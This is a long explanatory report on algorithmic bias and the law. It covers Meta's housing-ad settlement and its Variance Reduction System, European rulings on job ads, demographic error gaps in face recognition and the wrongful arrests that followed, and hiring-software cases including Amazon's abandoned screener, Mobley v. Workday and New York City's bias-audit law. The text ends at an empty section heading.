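### The housing case against Facebook

The early complaints were about targeting. In 2016, ProPublica reporters bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". To settle several lawsuits, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age, sex or postcode. Ali and colleagues warned that such limits could make delivery matter more, because a broader audience gives the platform's software more people to choose from.

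In the same month, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of housing discrimination, including in how it delivered ads. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" about delivery. Ali and colleagues published their evidence on ad delivery within days. Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so HUD referred it to the Justice Department, which filed suit and announced a settlement on the same day, 21 June 2022.

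The U.S. Department of Justice's case against Meta, Facebook's owner, was its first against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. The complaint alleged that Meta had encouraged advertisers to target by race, sex and other protected traits. It also alleged that Meta's algorithms used these traits to find people resembling an advertiser's existing customers and to decide who in the audience would receive an ad. The department claimed disparate treatment, because Meta had designed algorithms that relied on the traits, and disparate impact, because the results differed between groups.

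Meta agreed to withdraw the lookalike tool for housing ads and to build a system that would reduce disparities in delivery. It also paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. The court approved the agreement six days later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets, and the department said Meta would remain under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

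The case settled without a ruling on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which broadly protects online platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. In earlier litigation, Facebook had claimed this protection partly by arguing that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". That argument is hard to reconcile with the finding that an image invisible to people changed who was shown an ad.

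### The Variance Reduction System

Meta called its new system the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It corrects an ad's audience while the ad is running, by comparing two ratios. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the targeted people in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. The system adds up the differences across groups and halves the total:

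variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The variance is roughly the share of views that would have to move between groups for the two ratios to match. If men and women each had half of the eligible views, and 90% of a lumber ad's views went to men, the variance would be ½ × (0.4 + 0.4), or 40%. The goal is close to statistical parity among the people the advertiser targeted.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode. It needs the race estimate to measure the disparity, whereas St George's medical school inferred ethnicity from surnames to mark applicants down. When the disparity is too high, Meta's software raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users, which changes how often the ad wins. The software chooses these adjustments using a numerical summary of each user that does not explicitly include race or sex.

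The targets require a variance of 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and by estimated race for 81% of them. Guidehouse, a consulting firm paid by Meta, checks compliance every four months by recalculating the figures from data Meta supplies. It doesn't run its own test ads or receive information about costs.

### What the remedy achieved

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside Meta by running 36 pairs of ads. The two ads in each pair were identical except that one was labelled as housing, which switches VRS on. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised other things, including a hair product, golf, education and insurance. They used half the pairs to measure race and half to measure sex.

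In all 18 pairs, the variance by race was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. With VRS, it was below 5% in 15 pairs. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads without VRS, so there was less to correct. These figures somewhat overstate how well VRS works, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios and estimated them from the average audience of the ads that had VRS switched on. Those ads were bound to look close to their own average. But with VRS, ads for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women reached similar audiences, which is good evidence that the system works as Meta describes.

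VRS also reduced the number of users the average ad reached for the same budget by 9.8%, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Philosophers call this levelling down, meaning that the gap closes because the better-served group loses while nobody else gains.

Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where it has no binding targets, but the system had much less effect there. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without VRS, 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad.

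The settlement's terms allow weak compliance. They count views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also count every ad equally, regardless of size. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political ads, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of views. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. There is no evidence that it has done so, but Guidehouse's checks would not necessarily reveal it.

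The loss of reach was avoidable. When the researchers split a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the ads generally reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers couldn't do this because they don't know the race of their audience. Meta could do it for them using the estimates of race it already makes. But it would then be openly setting budgets by race and sex, which might lead to a disparate-treatment claim.

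### European rulings on job ads

In Europe, campaigners challenged Facebook over sex discrimination in job ads. The campaign group Global Witness ran test ads in six countries, including the Netherlands and France, and found that Facebook showed ads for mechanic jobs mostly to men and ads for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. Global Witness and the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

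On 18 February 2025, the institute found against Meta's Irish subsidiary, which manages Facebook's ads in Europe. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* identifies the decision as Opinion 2025-17. Prakken d'Oliveira, a Dutch law firm, summarised the finding as prohibited indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. According to KVIA, the institute held that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and said Meta must revise the algorithm. Requiring this proof from Meta matters greatly in practice, because Meta has the delivery data and the complainants had only their test ads.

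France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported. Neither body is a court. The Défenseur recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave it three months to say how, according to a fuller version of the story on LexisNexis. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

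### Advertiser, platform and users

Ali and colleagues point out that an employer who targets everybody may still be liable if Facebook shows the ad mostly to men. Facebook's reports would show the employer the imbalance by sex, though not by race. But the employer cannot correct it by targeting women, because Facebook removed that option in 2019 to prevent discrimination.

Users contribute to the pattern through their clicks, but no single user can see or change it. A woman who would have applied for the lumber job misses the ad partly because of what other people clicked on. Holding those people responsible would be odd, because they were only deciding what to read.

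The platform chose to predict clicks, runs the auction, and is the only party that can compare audiences across groups. That is a strong reason to place the main duty on the platform under any theory of shared responsibility, as the American settlement and both European rulings did. Under VRS, however, the advertiser pays for the correction. An employer who wanted a mixed audience from the start is charged more per person to undo a skew that the platform's predictions helped create.

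## Face recognition: unequal accuracy and wrongful arrests

COMPAS, the hospital algorithm and Facebook's ad auction all worked from records about people. Face recognition works from a photograph, and American police have jailed innocent people after it picked out the wrong face. Reports on the subject often confuse three different tasks:

- In gender classification, software guesses from one photograph whether it shows a man or a woman. It does not identify anybody.
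- In one-to-one matching, software compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person. Phones do this to unlock, and airport gates do it with passports.
- In one-to-many search, software compares one photograph with a whole database and returns the most similar faces. Police do this to put a name to a suspect.

Matching software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are. It counts a pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate, or the false positive rate for this task, is the share of pairs showing two different people that the software counts as matches.

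### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy concerns gender classification. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They built their own set of test photographs because existing sets showed mostly light-skinned people. In IJB-A, a US government set meant to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

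Their new set contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations' skin colours were towards either the dark or the light end of the range. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set. The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

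| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A system's average error rate depends on who is in the test. If the same four error rates applied to IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error would be about 2.2% and IBM's about 5.1%, with neither system any more accurate for darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by skin type alone can also miss the disparity between women and men. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, a figure that combines a very high error rate for women with a near-zero rate for men. An auditor therefore has to measure error rates for combinations of traits, such as skin type and gender, as well as for each trait separately.

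Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the gap, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. They used the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people with both lighter and darker skin. All of Microsoft's errors on these were for darker-skinned women.

Unrepresentative training data is a likely cause of the unequal accuracy. Software trained on few faces of a certain kind will have little basis for classifying them, and a test set that also has few of them won't reveal the weakness. Buolamwini and Gebru could not confirm this cause because the companies did not describe their training data. They also suggested that the errors might have less to do with skin colour than with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in that data.

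### The follow-up audit and Amazon's objection

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products in *Actionable Auditing* and found that overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. They also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out, and found that Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. Public criticism probably encouraged the first three companies to improve. Nobody had measured the other two earlier, so their progress is unknown.

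Amazon objected that the audit had used an outdated version of its product and had tested gender classification rather than the face matching it sold to police. Buolamwini replied that if a company's software is biased on one task involving faces, its other face products are probably biased too. Amazon was right that the error rate for classifying gender is weak evidence of the error rate for matching faces, but that was a reason to test matching as well. A government laboratory published such tests later that year.

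### Tests of face matching

For its 2019 tests of face recognition algorithms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. In one-to-one matching, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which is consistent with training data causing the gap. In one-to-many search, Black women had the highest rates of false matches, but some algorithms showed little difference between groups.

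These results are now seven years old. They also came from official photographs, not the surveillance stills that police often use.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, written for the companies that sell such products, pointed out that one group's error rate can be many times another's even when both are very low. One algorithm had a false match rate of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, and the rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men. Such low rates are much more reassuring to someone unlocking a phone than to someone whose photograph is in a police database.

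NIST still compares face recognition algorithms, and last updated its table in March 2025. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm to an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000, then compares the rates for people of different ages, sexes and regions of birth. Missed matches depend heavily on image quality, so better lighting can reduce them. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, so better cameras will not remove that difference.

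In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on tests of live face recognition, in which police cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. At the match threshold police were using, it found no statistically significant difference in false alarms between ethnic groups, but lower thresholds produced more false alarms for Black people.

The laboratory's results for searches of the Police National Database, published in December 2025, were much worse. At one setting, searches for people not in the database wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a difference again hidden by the average for one trait.

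### How a rare error becomes likely

Suppose police search for a suspect whose photograph is not in their database, so any match must be false. If each comparison has a false match rate f and there are n photographs, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The expected number of false matches in a search is the false match rate multiplied by the number of photographs searched. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a search of one million photographs would produce about 30 false matches.

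The next table applies the formula to the Security Industry Association's example. It assumes that all the photographs show people of the suspect's race and sex, and that the comparisons are independent.

| Suspect | False match rate | Chance with 1,000 photographs | Chance with 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.01% | 10% | 63% |
| Black man | 0.025% | 22% | 92% |
| Black woman | 0.1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

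A real database contains a mixture of people. To estimate the expected number of false matches for a suspect from group i, NIST (2022) multiplies the number of people in each group j by the false match rate between the two groups, then adds up the results:

expected false matches = Σ FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ

Face recognition algorithms more often confuse people with others of the same sex, age and origin. If police have arrested members of one group more often and so hold more of their photographs, innocent members of that group face a greater risk of a false match, even when the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

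The formula is only a guide because, as NIST notes, some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons. Police can also set a stricter threshold, but they will then miss more culprits. A system that always lists the closest faces, however weak the resemblance, will name an innocent person whenever the culprit is not in the database.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018, a thief took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible match. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes what followed. (The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, represented Williams.)

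A detective put Williams's current licence photograph in a line-up with five others. He showed the line-up to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had only watched the same poor footage. She picked Williams, but her choice added almost no evidence because the software had already selected him for resembling the man in the video. The ACLU (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup".

According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), detectives took no statements from people who had been in the store and collected no fingerprints or DNA. If they had checked where Williams was, they would have found that he was driving home from work outside Detroit. The complaint also accused the detective of leaving out facts that would have shown the magistrate that the face recognition search and the line-up were unreliable. The magistrate issued a warrant, and in January 2020 police arrested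 Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for 30 hours in a dirty, overcrowded cell.

Williams sued in April 2021. Detroit settled in June 2024 without admitting liability and agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. It also accepted new rules:

- Police may not hold a line-up on the strength of a face recognition lead alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
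- A lead followed by a line-up identification is never enough for an arrest warrant.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain a warrant.

For four years, the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) bars the police from weakening these protections. The protections would have stopped the case against Williams before the line-up, whatever the software's error rate.

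### Known wrongful arrests in 2026

By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a false match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). A case in Kentucky, which was not on the ACLU's list of states, brings the total to at least 16. The true number may be much higher, because police have sometimes concealed their use of face recognition from the courts. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many searches police run.

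Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU in April 2026, found that in at least seven of the 14 cases then known, police held a line-up after a face recognition search. In others, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two photographs. Officers also ignored obvious differences between the suspect and the person they arrested. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking. Trevis Williams, who was arrested in New York, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

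Kimberlee Williams, a white woman living in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back her name. The detectives did not check whether she had been in Maryland. In two of the three counties that charged her, the investigator had not told police that the identification came from software.

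Lawsuits over such arrests have had mixed results. A judge dismissed Woodruff's suit in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit proceed against the detective who had him arrested for check fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank.

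### Unequal accuracy or police practice

Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested are Black. Fortune (2025) reports that an earlier Washington Post investigation covered eight cases, seven of which involved Black people. Software that confuses Black faces more often would fit this pattern, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the harm came from unequal accuracy. The Post also found that police cameras are disproportionately installed in Black and brown neighbourhoods. Police may also search for Black suspects more often and hold more photographs of Black people. To separate these causes, researchers would need the number of searches by race, the contents of each database and the rate of false matches in actual use.

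Police practice explains more of the arrests than unequal accuracy does. If officers check an alibi, a height or a fingerprint after a false match, an innocent person may only have to answer a few questions. Software that was equally accurate for all groups would spread false matches more evenly, but officers who skipped those checks, as they did before arresting Kimberlee Williams, would still arrest innocent people. Better software could also make the remaining mistakes more convincing, because the people it wrongly selects may look more like the suspect.

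Warning officers that a match is only a lead has not prevented wrongful arrests. The ACLU of Maryland says that police received such a warning in most of the known cases and made the arrest anyway. In the cases the Post examined, some officers called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Detroit's rules are stronger because they specify what evidence police need before a line-up or a warrant. Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, all before the settlement, but three cases are too few to prove that the rules work.

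## Hiring software: Amazon's abandoned tool and the case against Workday

The people police wrongly arrested after a face recognition search eventually found out what had gone wrong, but rejected job applicants rarely learn whether software assessed them, let alone how it scored other applicants. Most of what the public knows about biased hiring software comes from leaks and lawsuits.

### Amazon's experimental CV screener

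Reuters revealed Amazon's tool in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on anonymous accounts from five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built software to score job applicants from one to five stars. One source said the aim was to feed in 100 CVs and hire the top five applicants. The team created 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models weighed some 50,000 terms that appeared in those CVs.

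By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool's scores for applicants to software development and other technical jobs were biased against women. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code in common programming languages, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

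Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. Barocas's "redundant encodings" explain why. A model that ignores "women's" can still use "executed" as a proxy for gender, and nobody can check 50,000 terms and all their combinations by hand.

The common explanation that the models preferred men because most of the CVs came from men is incomplete, because the result also depends on what the software was trained to predict. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women applied to a company, which hired 10% of each. Twenty of the women's CVs contained the word "women's", and two of those 20 women were hired. A model trained to predict whether an applicant was hired would give the word no weight, because the hiring rate was 10% with or without it. A model that scores CVs by their similarity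 to those of the 100 people hired may mark the word down, because only two of those CVs contain it. If the company had hired just one of the 20, the first model would mark the word down too, because it would be reproducing the company's own preference.

Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, describes the second kind of model and argues that software which looks for CVs like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* instead attributes the bias to records showing that Amazon tended to hire men over women. Dastin's report doesn't settle which account is right. On either account, the models copied past selections without checking whether the people selected did the job well. The program at St George's medical school had the same fault.

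Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. The anonymous sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's rankings but never relied on them alone. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin had no figures for how differently the models scored men and women, and nobody has shown that any woman missed out on a job because of them. The case is therefore good evidence of how a hiring model can go wrong, but not of how much harm such models do.

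### Mobley's complaint against Workday

Workday, a Californian company, sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another application was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

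Mobley alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. His CV didn't state his race or age, but it said he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. Some employers also required a Workday-branded personality test, and he said people with depression or anxiety were likely to do worse on it.

### When a software vendor is an employer's agent

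Federal employment discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor was neither. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. He filed another the next month, adding the argument that Workday was an agent of the employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported him, arguing that a vendor could be directly liable for discrimination caused by its software. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes this position as novel.

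Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 12 July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent but not as an employment agency (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company becomes an agent when an employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company does that job with people or with software.

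She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product plays no part in choosing whom to reject. Workday's tools allegedly did, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. An employment agency finds candidates for employers, whereas Mobley had found the jobs himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied.

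At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects every applicant from historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the rejections to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be, but Lin thought Congress had prevented this by including agents in the definition of an employer.

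The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool affects groups unequally is not the same as intending it to. She said he could ask to reinstate those claims if the evidence later showed intent. His disparate-impact claims, which don't require intent, went ahead.

Lin compared Mobley's rejections to more than 100 qualified people with his traits all failing to get jobs at one employer. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged are true and asks only whether the claim is plausible. The rejections would be much weaker as proof of discrimination. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million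 offers. About 7.6% of applications therefore led to an offer. If every application had the same chance, independently of the others, about 1 person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But applications by the same person are not independent, since somebody with a weakness that most employers care about will keep failing whatever their race or age. To separate that explanation from discrimination, the plaintiffs would need to compare many similarly qualified applicants.

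### The age claim

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can choose to join one lawsuit. The action was open to people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", pending or impossible to score.

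Workday objected that it did not recommend anyone, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. Lin pointed out that its website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". Workday also said that employers used the tools differently and that applicants had different qualifications. Lin replied that all the applicants' claims raised the same central question of whether the system disadvantaged people over 40. The standard at this stage was lenient, and the only consequence of her ruling was that other applicants would receive notice of the case.

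The collective later grew to include people scored by HiredScore, although Workday objected that HiredScore was a "separate product", as People Matters reported. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

In January 2026, Workday argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only existing employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. The Act forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that would deprive "any individual" of job opportunities, so the answer depends on which phrase a court emphasises. Two federal appeals courts, covering states that include Illinois and Florida, had already ruled that applicants are not covered, but a 2017 decision in Lin's district had ruled that they are. Workday said that the 2017 decision had been undermined by a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that stopped courts from deferring to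 agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Lin disagreed in March 2026 and kept the claim, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The appeals court for California could still side with Workday after a final judgment, which would end the age claim regardless of the evidence.

### The rulings of June 2026

On 1 June, the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data from Workday's own bias tests, so the company did not have to hand it over. Three weeks later, in a statement reported by The American Bazaar, Workday said it tests its products rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs can't use the withheld data to check that claim, so they must measure any disparity from other records.

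On 22 June, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that the law did not apply. She held that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Workday took part in the misconduct from its Californian headquarters, according to *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026). The ruling lets the plaintiffs pursue state-law claims for applicants across the country.

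Lin also allowed a claim to proceed under the Americans with Disabilities Act that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. A model that marks down gaps will penalise someone who stopped work for a year to have cancer treatment, even if it has no medical information. A recruiter reading the same CV might do the same. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

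### Workday's defence

Workday denies all the claims. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability, and that customers keep full control of hiring. If that is true, it is a good defense against the claim of intentional discrimination, which Lin has already dismissed. The defense is weaker against the disparate impact claim, because a tool can disadvantage a group without identifying its members, as Amazon's did.

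The company's newer arguments are about evidence. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of applicants. Workday opposed them on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings:

- The three disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.
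- For most of the 15,000 people in the collective, there is no evidence that any of these features ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.
- The plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

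The last of these weakens any inference from a long run of rejections, including Mobley's. It doesn't show that the features are harmless, because most applications fail anyway and a modest effect would not be visible in a few people's experiences. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants reached an interview, both at employers that used a feature and at employers that did not. That requires the applicants' ages, which an expert could perhaps estimate from graduation dates, much as Meta estimates race from surname and postcode.

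No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027, but they concern only whether applicants can sue as a group. If Workday wins, people in the collective would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few people could afford the experts needed to analyse such software in a suit over a single lost job.

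### iTutorGroup and Eightfold

Discrimination was much easier to prove in the case of iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, in 2020 the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth but otherwise identical details, and got an interview. The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging that the company had turned away more than 200 qualified people because of their age. iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

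Comparing a date of birth with a cut-off needs no machine learning, though lawyers often call this settlement the first in America over AI in hiring. The rule was disparate treatment written into the software, and changing the date of birth on an application was enough to reveal it. Mobley could not have run the same test on Workday's software. If a model infers age from a graduation date, the length of a career and the names of old software packages, an applicant would have to change most of the CV to appear younger, and the two applications would then differ in experience as well as age.

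*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026 against another vendor of hiring software, alleges that the company compiles profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure, according to Mills. The plaintiffs rely on consumer-reporting law, which Congress wrote in 1970 mainly for credit agencies, rather than on discrimination law. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a report on an applicant must first get the applicant's permission, and must provide a copy before using it to reject them. The applicant can then dispute any errors.

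If the law covers Eightfold's scores, applicants could see their reports without proving that the software disadvantages any group. Eric Loomis never got to see how COMPAS calculated his score, and a right to see the report might not have shown him, since the law lets people correct facts but does not require a company to justify how it weighs them. The main dispute will probably be whether Eightfold supplies reports about people, as a credit agency does, or only software that employers use to read applications they already have.

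### Bias audits in New York City

New York City tried to make employers look for bias before anyone sued. Under its Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants in advance about the tool. The audit centres on the impact ratio, a measure of how far a tool departs from statistical parity:

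impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 600 people apply to an employer whose software decides who gets an interview. (The figures are invented, with only two ethnic groups to keep the table short.)

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 90 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 80 | 26.7% | 0.89 |
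| White applicants | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

The last ratio compares Black women with the other combinations of race and sex, which each have a selection rate of 30%. The city requires auditors to calculate these combined ratios as well as separate ones for race and sex. Buolamwini and Gebru made the same kind of combined comparison for face software.

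The usual standard for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a substantially different rate of selection. Under this rule, the tool's ratios for women and for Black applicants pass, but its ratio for Black women fails. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

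The rule is crude because it ignores the number of applicants. If only 10 Black women had applied and the tool had selected two, the ratio would still be 0.67, but one more selection would raise it to 1.00. A very large employer could pass with a ratio of 0.85 even if the disparity was almost certainly not due to chance.

Many tools score applicants without selecting them. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a gap near the top. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

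### Compliance with the New York law

Few employers seem to have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that posted no audit is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers. Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, because publishing a ratio of 0.67 would give rejected applicants evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

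The city agency responsible for enforcement did little to find out which employers were covered. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Mills reports that the main failings were misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the published audits. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the fines could be substantial if the city imposed them.

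### Whether a bias audit tests the right thing

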